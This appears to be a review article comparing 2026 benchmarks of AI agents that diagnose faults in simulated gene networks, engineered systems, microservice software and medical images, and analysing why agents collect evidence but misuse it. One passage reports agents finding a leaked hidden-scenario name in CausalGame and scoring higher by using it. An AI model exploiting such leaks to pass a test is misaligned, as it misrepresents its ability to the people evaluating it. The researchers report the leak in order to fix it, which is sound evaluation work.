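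However, 53 is the number of organisms that someone who already knew the network could diagnose. An agent has to infer the network from the same few experiments, and the LUCA paper acknowledges that different networks can fit the same results. Even a perfect agent could therefore presumably diagnose fewer than 53 organisms with 31 experiments.

Choosing between rival explanations also doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Models were right in 31% of sessions on organisms where the true fault had no rival, and in 30% where it had rivals that experiments could rule out. When there were no rivals, an agent that could work out how each fault would affect the traits could have found the answer from the first readout.

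The agents usually found useful evidence. In the 43 organisms with at least one rival that experiments could rule out, 24.1% of the experiments they chose were discriminating, compared with 19.2% for random choices. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one discriminating experiment before committing to a diagnosis, typically with 16 experiments still to come. Yet diagnosis accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30. An earlier audit of about 25,000 research-agent runs also found that agents often ignore evidence, but the auditors had no hidden fault to check the conclusions against.

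The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the agents could have found this evidence without looking for it. If 19.2% of the available experiments are discriminating, ten random ones will include at least one about 88% of the time. Similarly, *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) classes roughly half of the agents' turns in a simulated appliance as confirmatory tests, which were generally not strategic. The 91% also counts experiments that ruled out any rival, including rivals the agent had never considered, so some of those sessions may have contained no strong evidence against the agent's final answer.

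Signal faults are a clearer example of agents failing to use evidence they collected. A signal that is permanently on can look just like a gene that is stuck high. To tell them apart, the agent can switch on the suspected signal, which will change nothing if the signal is already on. Eight organisms had this kind of fault, and the seven models were tested on them in a total of 56 sessions. Agents ran the right test before committing to an answer in 36 of those sessions. Only one session earned any credit. In it, GPT-4o named the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

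In another session, the agent came to suspect gene G008 and tested it in experiments 5, 6 and 7, with a different intervention each time. The researchers used the simulator to predict each result, both for a fault in G008 and for the true fault. All three results were closer to the prediction for the true fault. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then submitted G008 as its diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong, but the repair worked. In experiment 22, when it could no longer change its answer, the agent happened to run a test that clearly separated the two faults. One trait should have been 0.79 if G008 were faulty, but it was 0.60.

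The agent had less reason to drop G008 than this summary may suggest. None of its earlier single-gene experiments separated the two faults by more than 0.10, so the results were only weak evidence against G008. The agent would have needed to know what a faulty G008 should have produced to notice even this weak evidence.

### Predicting what each cause would produce

Gogleva and colleagues tested this step directly by giving the models written questions about evidence from real sessions. The easiest question described one experiment and two candidate faults, stated the reading each fault would produce, and gave the actual reading. The model had to say which fault the result supported, or that it couldn't tell. A second version also gave the model a working hypothesis and asked whether to keep it. When the result distinguished between the two faults, six of the seven models were almost always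 right on both versions. The seventh, DeepSeek, abandoned its hypothesis in about a quarter of the cases where the evidence supported it.

The harder questions used the full record of a real session, cut off just before the agent gave its diagnosis. Each of the 43 organisms had one record, with a median of 22 experiments, and all seven models read the same records. The researchers then removed the help in stages.

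| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One result, two candidate faults and the reading each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| Full record, two candidate faults and the readings each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| Full record and two candidate faults | 0.51–0.74 |
| Full record only | 0.37–0.77 |

Adding the rest of the record lowered the models' scores only slightly, so they could find the decisive result among 20 or so others. Their scores dropped much more when they had to work out for themselves what results to expect from each fault. Within the margin of error, four of the seven models did no better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. This larger drop was about the same size when the researchers repeated the comparison on records from Qwen's sessions instead of Claude's.

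This is good evidence about where the diagnosis fails, but it doesn't show that poor reasoning explains the whole failure. The predictions came from a simulator that has the network built in, so supplying them gave the models information that may not have been in the record, as well as saving them some work. The researchers also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for working out how a fault spreads through 20 genes. Oddly, Qwen named the fault outright in 77% of the records but chose correctly between two faults in only 53%, although choosing should be easier.

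Results on the same questions suggest that weaker models diagnose fewer organisms partly because they run poor experiments. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these 43 organisms when it ran its own investigations, and 37% when it read records that came almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 77%, while Opus's stayed at 58%.

The models were also bad at recognising when a result was uninformative. Suppose the expected reading is 0.60 under one fault and 0.62 under the other, and the actual reading is 0.63. With noise of about 0.05, which the prompt stated, the difference is too small to identify the fault. On 43 questions like this, the models correctly answered that the result was undetermined only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the fault whose expected reading was closer. When they had a working hypothesis, they dropped it because of such a result in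 5 to 13 of the 43 cases. An agent with this habit may treat noise as evidence many times in a session.

### Testing the faulty gene in both directions

In most successful sessions, the agent had pushed the faulty component both up and down before giving its diagnosis. Accuracy was 0.71 in the 156 sessions where it did so, 0.04 in the 156 where it tested the component in only one direction, and 0 in the 108 where it never tested the component. The three groups ranked in the same order for every model. Biologists use a similar method when they compare the effects of switching a gene off with those of overactivating it.

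But this doesn't prove that testing a gene in both directions leads to better diagnosis. An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it thoroughly, so the suspicion could explain both the extra test and the correct answer. The researchers also knew which gene was faulty when they sorted the sessions. An agent without that knowledge could easily test the wrong gene in both directions, and the agent that blamed G008 had tried three different interventions on it. A fair trial would require telling a randomly chosen half of the agents to test each of their leading suspects in both directions, and Gogleva and colleagues did not run one.

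### Prediction and success without understanding

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did change what its agents had to do, but on a different task. The agent studies imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature and conductivity, affect one another and the resonance frequency through hidden equations. It starts with a few past measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of another that obeys the same equations. At each step it also writes down which properties it thinks affect which. The system has no fault, so the task tests whether the agent can explain a normal system, not an anomaly.

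A model could make good predictions without having a good explanation. On crystals with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted 92% of frequencies correctly from past measurements alone, but its map of causes had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its F1 score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

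Many of the failures came from stopping too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the experiments unused, but the failed runs tended to end with equations that contradicted measurements the agent had already made. When the researchers added a step that checked the final hypothesis against the data, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable crystals rose from 48% to 60%. This fits LUCA's finding that agents collect evidence and then don't use it. An agent in CausaLab can calculate what its hypothesis predicts from the equation it has written down. LUCA's models found it hard to work out such predictions, so the same check may not help them.

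In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent designs a drone by deciding how much armour to give each of seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it can inspect only those that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Most of the returning drones therefore have damaged antennas, which wrongly suggests that the drone needs a stronger antenna. The agent submits a final design and a written explanation, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

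The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0% survival. The highest possible rate was 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and armouring every part equally gave 52.7%. The explanations were far worse than the designs, with only 5% to 7% of sessions earning credit for causal reasoning. Two sessions in the harder family of scenarios reached the best possible survival rate, but both scored zero for causal reasoning. Letting GPT-5.5 reason more made no consistent difference.

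These explanation scores are less reliable than LUCA's, because language models did the grading and agreed only moderately on causal reasoning. But the designs support the same conclusion. In about one in ten sessions of the antenna scenarios, the agent found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. Understanding also seems to have helped in practice. Among designs that did very well in the small trial batches, those from agents with a sound causal explanation did 3 points better in the final test, while the rest did 4.5 points worse.

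Agents can also succeed by finding the answer instead of working it out. Chen and colleagues discovered that their software was leaking the name of the hidden scenario, and they fixed the leak before collecting their main results. Agents that found the name scored 18.5 points higher on average.

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tests AI agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. The agent has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to find the rules. Separate copies of the model propose hypotheses, choose which to test and run the experiments. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule of a world built around causal relationships. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores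 had risen considerably over the previous six months.

Rowstron and Chadha's scoring is generous. They report the best of three attempts and deduct nothing for false rules, so an agent that finds three true rules and invents two false ones gets the same ARIA score as one that finds only the three true rules. LUCA does penalise false answers, because it allows only one. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since a recent model may find many true causes and still mix them with false ones.

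### Newer models and simpler programs

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), whose repair task resembles LUCA's. A production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has lost output, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It learns of the loss at the start, so the task again doesn't test detection. Of about 25 controls, some act on the cause, some relieve only the symptom, some do harm and some do nothing. The researchers assigned these roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't reveal which control does what.

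They score a fix by how much of the lost benefit it recovers:

B = (output with the fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix)

A harmful fix scores zero, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In one greenhouse, correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a fix must reach about 1,005 to pass. The agent must also give a causal account. It must name a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, list the measurements that are merely correlated with the output, and say which way each effective control works.

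GPT-6 Astra's fix and account both passed in 43% of 54 systems, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Scores varied a lot between runs, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems.

Across all 12 models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account. This agrees with LUCA, but the gap between repair and diagnosis was much smaller for the GPT-6 models. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra explained 22 of its 27 working fixes correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of 27, while Claude Opus 5.5 explained 9 of 21. These results suggest that a large gap isn't inevitable, but they don't show that the GPT-6 models would do well on LUCA, because the samples are small and ACED requires a different kind of explanation.

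LUCA left open whether more experiments or more memory would help agents, and ACED found that each can help at least some models. LUCA's comparison of longer and shorter sessions couldn't settle the question about experiments. In ACED, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate on both parts from 17% to 30%. Agents in ACED normally carried only their own notes from one turn to the next, and letting GPT-6 Astra see the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%.

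Agents in ACED mostly acted on the evidence they found, and one that had run a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time. The difference from LUCA may be that a working fix usually shows up directly as higher output, whereas an experiment that distinguishes between faults in LUCA helps only an agent that can work out what result each fault would have produced. The GPT-6 models more often failed earlier, while looking for a fix. They tested an effective control in the helpful direction in almost 90% of sessions but found a working dose or combination in only about half. When a fault had two independent causes, no model fixed the system more than 6% of the time.

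Fixing a system may not require any understanding of it. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. The program found a working fix in 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. However, the program was poor at stating the mechanism.

LUCA has no comparably strong program, which makes it hard to judge how difficult its diagnoses are. One of its baselines simply blocks each gene once and adds up the effects, yet it beat three of the seven language models at repair. Another, CausalSweep, is given the formula for updating the genes but not the weights. It diagnosed none of the easy organisms, 10% of the medium ones and 55% of the hard ones, where it beat every language model. The researchers don't explain why it did best on the hardest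 cases, which makes it an odd standard for comparison. A program that kept a list of possible faults and updated their probabilities after each experiment would be a fairer standard for diagnosis, but none of the baselines does this.

Established methods can beat language models on related tasks. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked agents to work out which variables in a simulated system affect which. A standard statistical method, combined with a simple rule for choosing experiments, scored 42.7% on a measure of correctly recovered causal links. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, about the same as random guessing. The language models reported too many links, while the statistical method reported too few. Deb and colleagues present these results as a check of a benchmark still under development, so the exact size of the gap is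 uncertain.

LUCA's numbers may also change, because Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed errors in the simulation that affect some results and are preparing a second version. The models it tested are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones may be better at the step where those models failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how that model turned unfamiliar game environments into compact sets of logical rules, which it used to track the game and plan its moves. An agent that could do the same for a gene network could work out what results each fault would produce. This remains a guess until someone runs the newer models on LUCA, because gene networks are noisy and have hidden parts, unlike games with fixed rules.

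All these systems are also simpler than real ones in ways that could help or hurt an agent. LUCA's organisms have exactly one fault, and the agent knows this. But the simulation gives the agent no record of which faults are common, and the invented names make most of a biologist's or engineer's knowledge unusable. The appliance study notes that some real faults are more common than others, so a model that seldom suggests rare ones may be behaving sensibly. Such a model would score lower in a simulation that picks faults at random, but might do better on real equipment.

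## Diagnosing faults injected into computer systems

Engineers can also inject a known fault into real software. They set up a test copy of an application, send it simulated customer traffic, break one part on purpose and record how every other part behaves. They then know the true cause almost as reliably as in a simulation, but the readings come from working programs and include noise and misleading alarms.

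Most of these tests use microservice applications, such as an online shop built from dozens of small programs, called services, that send one another requests over a network. Each service runs as one or more copies, called pods, on machines called nodes. To find a fault, an engineer or an AI agent reads metrics (numbers such as memory use, sampled every minute or so), logs (messages that the programs write) and traces (records of which service called which, and how long each call took).

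A fault in one service usually sets off alarms in others. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such fault through an online shop. The network address of the inventory service stopped pointing to any of its pods, so the cart service's calls to inventory to check stock failed. Cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, and the errors then appeared in the frontend, the part that customers see. Inventory reported no errors, but its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. Anyone tracing the alarms back from the frontend would find many errors in cart and none in inventory, and might well stop at cart.

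None of the studies in this section measures detection. The researchers give the agent the time of the problem, the alerts or a user's complaint, and score only its explanation.

The answer keys have some flaws. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cloud-OpsBench* that Kubernetes, the software that usually manages the pods, may work around an injected fault before it does any harm. They rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because these caused no stable or diagnosable symptoms. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases from eight datasets and kept 348. In 56 of the cases, neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault. An agent that fails on such a case may not have made a mistake, because the cause may not be identifiable.

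### OpenRCA's task and scoring

OpenRCA, which Xu and colleagues released in 2025, has 335 cases from three systems called Bank, Telecom and Market. The agent receives half an hour of records, about 2 GB, far more than a model can read at once. The agent is also told whether to look for one root cause or two. Depending on the question, it must name the faulty component, the reason (such as "container memory load"), the start time, or some combination.

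A start time counts as correct if it is within 60 seconds of the true one, and an answer with the wrong number of causes scores zero. A case earns the full score only if every requested field is right, but many questions don't request every field. In one part of the Market data, 33 of the 78 cases require a single field and only 6 require all three. Guessing is still very unlikely to succeed on most questions, since Market has 56 possible components and 15 possible reasons, or 840 combinations.

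Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested GPT-5.2 on 70 Market cases. A program first picked out the abnormal readings so that GPT-5.2 would not have to search the raw files. The faulty component had abnormal readings in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 cases at least one of them was within a minute of the fault's true start time. But GPT-5.2 earned the full score in only 12 cases, or 17%.

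The 69 is a weak measure of detection, so these figures are only weak evidence of excellent detection followed by poor explanation. For many metrics, the program flags any reading above the 95th percentile for that day, so about one reading in 20 counts as abnormal even in a healthy component. With dozens of metrics per component, most healthy components probably had flagged readings too. The result does show that GPT-5.2 nearly always had some evidence about the right component.

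### An auditor who knows the answer

To find out why GPT-5.2 failed, Gopal and Krishnan had a second agent, also running GPT-5.2, audit all 70 cases. They gave the auditor the correct answer, the first agent's full record and every flagged reading for the faulty component, and told it to reconstruct a path from the evidence to the answer. The auditor classed a mistake in a field as a reasoning gap if the data contained the signal needed for that field, and as data ambiguity if no source it could reach contained the signal.

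| Field | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, 120 of the 130 mistakes were reasoning gaps. The reason was the hardest field to get right and the one for which the evidence was most often insufficient.

The auditor probably overcounts reasoning gaps. Suppose two services slow down in the same minute but only one is faulty. An auditor who knows which one will find its slowdown in the data, trace a path from there to the answer and record a reasoning gap. But the same readings would have supported the wrong answer equally well, and the auditor doesn't check for that. The category also includes signals that were in the data but that the first agent never brought up, so some of these mistakes come from not looking at the data rather than from reasoning badly about it.

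Two site reliability engineers, whose job is to keep online services running, reviewed 30 of the auditor's verdicts. They agreed with the auditor about as well as they agreed with each other. However, they had also seen the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem. In LUCA, the simulation of diseased organisms, researchers could calculate which rival causes each result ruled out. On OpenRCA, a fair check would give engineers the same evidence without the answer, which Gopal and Krishnan did not do.

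Data ambiguity can also be overcounted. In one case, the cart service had repeated network transmissions, but the program that picks out abnormal readings flagged them only on a node that did not host cart. The raw records may still have contained the signal.

### The earliest anomaly and the largest one

Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 a five-step procedure. In one step, it had to order the candidates by when their abnormal readings began and keep the earliest, because a cause comes before its effects. In one case, the shipping service was reading huge amounts of data from disk. GPT-5.2 listed it as a candidate with the right start time, but then dismissed it as "later onset → likely downstream amplification" and blamed the checkout service. The checkout service was also reading from disk, but its flagged volume was about 155 times smaller.

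The earliest abnormal reading in a window may have nothing to do with the fault, even though causes come before effects. The engineers who built the Market data injected faults a median of 26.6 minutes apart, which is less than the length of a window. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings in many windows were left over from the previous fault, though they did not test this. Sampling once a minute can also make a cause and its quick effects look simultaneous.

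They tested the rule itself by deleting it and leaving the rest of the procedure in place. The share of full scores on 78 cases from a second Market deployment rose from 14.1% to 24.4%. The share of predicted start times that fell exactly on the edge of the window, where no fault had started, dropped from 53% to 15%, and the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34. The timing improved greatly, but the gain in full scores is only eight cases from a single run and could be chance (p = 0.057).

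The component with the largest anomaly is often not the faulty one. Gopal and Krishnan wrote a simple program that ranks components by how far their readings depart from normal. When they told it which set of metrics to search, its top three included the faulty component in 64% of cases. Without that hint, its top three did so in 14% of cases, about the same as chance.

A similar program called NSigma did better on the cases that Bi and colleagues collected, ranking the true cause first 38.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for random guessing. It was right in 62% of cases where a component ran short of a resource such as memory, which made that component's own metrics jump, but in only 15% of cases involving errors, outages, wrong settings or network breaks. In the inventory case, it ranked the decisive metric 372nd out of 373 because it gives high scores only to readings that rise, and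 inventory's requests had fallen.

Language models make the same mistake without being told to. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analyzed 154 wrong diagnoses. In 42% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% of those by Qwen 3.5 Plus, the agent assumed the most prominent anomaly was the cause without checking whether it was a symptom. In another of their tests, a disk fault on a storage node showed up only as slow responses elsewhere, and the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy.

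### Rules learned from past incidents

The agent may also lack knowledge an experienced engineer would have, such as which readings distinguish one fault from another. Gopal and Krishnan turned the 70 audit reports into 158 written rules covering 15 types of fault. Under one rule, the agent should attribute the fault to disk reading when disk reads jump suddenly from almost nothing, even if the processor is also overloaded.

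They tested the rules on the second Market deployment, whose incidents had not been used to write the rules. This deployment has the same services and types of fault as the first, but different individual components.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Full score, 78 cases |
|---|---|
| Five-step procedure, no rules | 14.10% |
| Procedure and rules written from the fault names and list of metrics alone | 19.23% |
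| Procedure without the "earliest anomaly" step, no rules | 24.36% |
| Procedure and rules written by hand | 24.36% |
| No procedure, no rules | 28.21% |
| Procedure and rules mined from audits | 35.90% |
| No procedure, rules mined from audits | 42.31% |

The rise from 14.10% to 35.90% is the only result in the table that remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rules corrected the diagnosis in 19 cases and made it wrong in 2 that had been right. The weaker result for rules written from names alone suggests that the details of real incidents mattered. Under many of those rules, the agent had to look for readings that never appeared in the flagged data.

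The mined rules also changed the procedure, so their benefit can't be credited to knowledge alone. About a quarter of them concern how to set the start time or choose between candidates, and seven directly contradict the "earliest anomaly" step, so part of the benefit came from undoing a bad instruction. The rules also depend on having enough solved incidents, and diagnosis did not improve for fault types with only one or two past examples. Both deployments run the same application, so the rules may not work on a different one.

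### The right component with an incomplete explanation

Naming the faulty component tells an engineer where to look, but not necessarily what is wrong or how the fault reached the customers. Lu and colleagues examined this by recording 5,000 investigations of faults in a train-ticket application. They ran nine agent designs with Qwen 3.5 Plus on 500 faults, and ran one of the nine again on the same faults with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also mapped the route each fault had taken from service to service. At the end of each investigation, the agent named the faulty service and drew its own map of the route.

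Even when agents named the right service, their maps were incomplete or partly wrong. The best design reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of about 0.83 for the list of affected services and 0.67 for the links between them. A service's own readings can show that it is affected, but the agent must work out which way the fault travelled before it can draw a link.

Switching the best design from Qwen to Claude raised the share of correctly named services from 79.2% to 90.0%. Among the correct answers, however, the score for links barely moved, from 0.66 to 0.67. Lu and colleagues report that OpenRCA 2.0 found a similar gap: 76.0% of agents named a correct service, and 61.5% followed a verified route. An engineer may not need every link to fix the fault, so a score of 0.67 isn't necessarily a practical failure, but it does mean that the score for naming the service overstates how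 much of the incident the agent explained.

The Qwen agents were much less accurate when the fault was further from the alarm. Claude Code, a coding agent run with Qwen as its model, was right 89.5% of the time when the fault was two links from the alarm and 57.1% of the time when it was five links away. Claude Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, at 88.2% and 85.7%. The percentages at five links imply only about 21 cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

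Wang and colleagues measured a different kind of incompleteness with Cloud-OpsBench, a set of 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two applications. They injected each fault into a live system and saved the results of queries an engineer might run. For each case, every agent works from the same saved results, chooses which ones to look up, and must name both the faulty component and the type of fault.

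Models were usually better at locating a fault than at identifying its type. In the smaller application, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases, the right type of fault in 69%, and both in 68%. So in about 18% of cases it named the right component but gave the wrong type of fault or none. In the larger application, some models were better at identifying the type. Qwen 3.5 Plus identified the type of fault in 79% of cases and the component in 67%. When a shared database fails, for example, the error messages may appear in the logs of a service that uses it, and the agent may wrongly name that service as the faulty component.

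The researchers also listed the facts an agent would need to establish to justify each diagnosis, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. In the smaller application, GPT-5 gave the right answer without establishing all of these facts in 33.1% of cases, nearly half of its correct diagnoses. Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without checking the setting or resource that caused it. In 22, its evidence could not rule out other faults, so the correct answer was partly a guess. In the other 5, the agent found a valid route that the researchers had not listed.

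If those proportions hold for GPT-5, about one in ten of its correct diagnoses in that application involved guessing. Conversely, some weaker models collected all the required evidence and still gave a wrong diagnosis, a problem that also appeared in LUCA. Qwen 3 14B did this in 21.7% of cases.

The eleven models in this study averaged 59% on the smaller application and 49% on the larger one. The 2.8% average that Salimi and colleagues found with built-in reasoning switched off or minimised is therefore a poor guide to what models can do. But nearly every model failed to diagnose the hardest faults. In the larger application, GPT-5 diagnosed none of the injected slowdowns, which leave every pod looking healthy while delays spread through many services.

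### Lists of common mistakes

Taeyoon Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models on all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into twelve recurring pitfalls. Gopal and Krishnan report that the main pitfalls occurred in both weaker and stronger models, and that better prompts alone did not remove them. According to Bi and colleagues, Kim's group traced the errors to the agents' shared design more than to the models.

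*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) tried to isolate models' reasoning by giving them a list of alerts and a description of how the system's parts connect, so they didn't have to search raw data. The six open-weight models tested, all old and mostly small, still did poorly. The best one included the right location and type of fault among its three guesses 36% of the time on one system and 9% on a larger one.

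The researchers listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 investigations. Four were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when one of these was present, but this doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong answers.

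Models were worse at locating faults without metrics and worse at naming the type of fault without logs, but removing traces often improved their answers. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service called which and ignored other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. So extra evidence can make an explanation worse, at least for weak models.

Lu and colleagues classify mistakes by whether the agent never collected the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with unsupported reasoning. Most of Qwen's failures were of the first kind. In 68% of its failures, for instance, it claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without checking any calls between the two. Claude Sonnet collected more evidence but often misread it. In 86% of its failures, it confused the calling service's side of a reading with the called service's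 side.

They then built DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that can be added to existing agents. Before the first query, it gives the agent an overview of the available data and a list of checks. Before the agent gives its final answer, DiagGuard prompts it to compare that answer with the evidence collected. DiagGuard raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset they tried.

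The extremes come from a set of 57 cases, where 3.5 points is two cases. The agent that gained 35.1 points had started at 3.5%. A sounder estimate comes from 400 incidents, each run five times, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. Agents with DiagGuard gave up less often after a failed query and more often tested the links they claimed. They misread the evidence about as often as before, so DiagGuard seems to help agents search for evidence more than it helps them interpret it.

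Lu and colleagues' results also offer some support for Kim's conclusion about agent design. The same agent made a similar mix of mistakes with two models, and the mix varied more between agents.

### Simple scaffolds and hand-built agents

Many specialised agents have a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop around the model) that fixes much of the investigation in advance. The scaffold may follow a written procedure, pass the work between several roles or hold a vote. Bi and colleagues compared five published agents of this kind with three much simpler scaffolds. In the first, the model gets a single package of evidence and answers in one call. In the second, it writes its own database queries. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which lets the model write and run any code.

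They used 90 cases from their screened set and scored only whether the agent's first answer was the faulty component. The table omits a sixth model, which often failed to finish.

| Scaffold | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68.9% | – | 85.6% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Database queries | 68.5% | 71.1% | 78.9% | 84.1% | – |
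| Single call | 60.4% | 60.0% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 82.2% |
| Best hand-built agent | 54.4% | 46.7% | 63.3% | – | – |

On each of the first three models, every simple scaffold scored higher than every hand-built agent, although the single call's lead on Luna could be due to chance. Averaged over those models, the simple scaffolds scored between 65% and 77%, and the hand-built agents between 16% and 53%.

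The inventory fault shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. The agent FoA blamed the cart service after choosing a general procedure that never reads the logs. Another agent, mABC, followed the chain of failing calls and also stopped at cart, because it examined only services that were still receiving calls. With the same model, GPT-6 Luna, all three simple scaffolds found inventory. When the model wrote its own queries, it searched the logs for errors, found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory, and then checked how many requests inventory was receiving.

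One case isn't enough to explain the whole gap. Bi and colleagues counted the model calls that each agent's program fixed in advance. The simple scaffolds had none, and every hand-built agent had some. But hand-built agents with fewer fixed calls were not consistently more accurate than those with more. The researchers did not test whether removing the fixed calls from a hand-built agent improved it.

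The comparison also put FoA at a slight disadvantage. FoA normally receives an alert naming the type of fault and uses it to choose a procedure, but Bi and colleagues withheld that information because it would have revealed part of the answer. They also had to reimplement three of the five agents from their published descriptions.

Other evidence also suggests this. In Lu and colleagues' tests with Qwen, the four general-purpose agents scored 65% to 80%, while the five built for diagnosing computer faults scored 43% to 53%. GPT-5.2 also did better on OpenRCA without its five-step procedure, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Written knowledge still seems useful, since the mined rules helped GPT-5.2 with or without the procedure. Bi and colleagues suggest giving the model procedures as optional guidance.

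The study doesn't show how much of the gap between simple scaffolds and hand-built agents remains with stronger models, because the hand-built agents ran only on Luna, Haiku and Flash. There was no sign of the gap closing across those three. The best simple scaffold led the best hand-built agent by about 14 points on Luna, the weakest model, 24 on Haiku and 22 on Flash. A hand-built agent would need to score 87% to match the best simple scaffold on GPT-6.1 Sol, and none scored above 63.3% on any model tested.

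For the simple scaffolds, a stronger model mostly improved how the agent used the evidence. Replacing Luna with Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points, even though the agents queried the faulty component in only two to five more cases out of a hundred. Sol was also more consistent. Over three attempts at each case, agents using Luna both succeeded and failed in about a third of the cases, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Giving the same model more time to reason raised accuracy by only two to four points.

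Even with the newest models, the best scaffolds failed on about 13% of the cases. Some of these cases may have had no clear answer. Bi and colleagues found three in which the data showed little trace of the fault or also contained a competing, unlabelled anomaly. Agents also did poorly when the fault was in a node. They mentioned the right node in 85% to 90% of runs but usually blamed a pod or service running on it.

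The 87% is for naming the component alone, so these models could probably explain fewer of the faults fully. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models on naming the component, the reason and the start time together.

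## Medical images and clinical cases

Radiologists often have to decide whether a scan shows anything unusual at all, whereas engineers usually learn of a computer fault from an alarm. Medical images therefore suit a joint test, in which a system must both notice an anomaly and explain it. The closest to such a test is a side experiment in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of rare anatomy.

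One study used 200 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and photographs. Half show a rare variant, such as a hand with six fingers, a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined into one) or a heart that points to the patient's right. The other half show the same body parts with the usual anatomy. Ten vision-language models from 2025, which process images as well as text, had to detect whether each image showed anything atypical and, if so, identify it. GPT-5 then judged each explanation against the name of the variant.

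### Flagging an image and saying what is unusual about it

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best explanations. It flagged 99 of the 100 atypical images and named the right variant in 34.1% of those. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each flagged 93 and correctly explained no larger a share of them, so each gave at most 32 correct explanations.

The detection scores overstate how well the models detect anomalies, because most models also flagged most of the typical images. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 4B flagged all 100 atypical images, but a program that flags every image would do the same.

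This also makes the 34.1% hard to interpret. Suppose a model misses that the kidneys are joined in an image of a horseshoe kidney, but calls the image atypical because it identifies a cyst. The test counts this as a correct detection with a wrong explanation. The low score may come mostly from anomalies the models missed, not from anomalies they detected but explained wrongly. Some of the "wrong" explanations may also be true, since Mayer and colleagues chose each image for one feature and could not rule out other abnormalities in it. And a correct answer in this test only names what is unusual, not what caused it.

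The main experiment in the same study suggests that many of the failures start with perception. The researchers asked 25 models simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys or fingers they show. GPT-5 answered 79.9% correctly for typical anatomy and 43.9% for atypical anatomy, while three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. When the models were wrong, they often gave the answer that would be right for most people. They counted two separate kidneys in 96% of the cases where the kidneys had fused, and five digits in 74% of the cases with extra ones.

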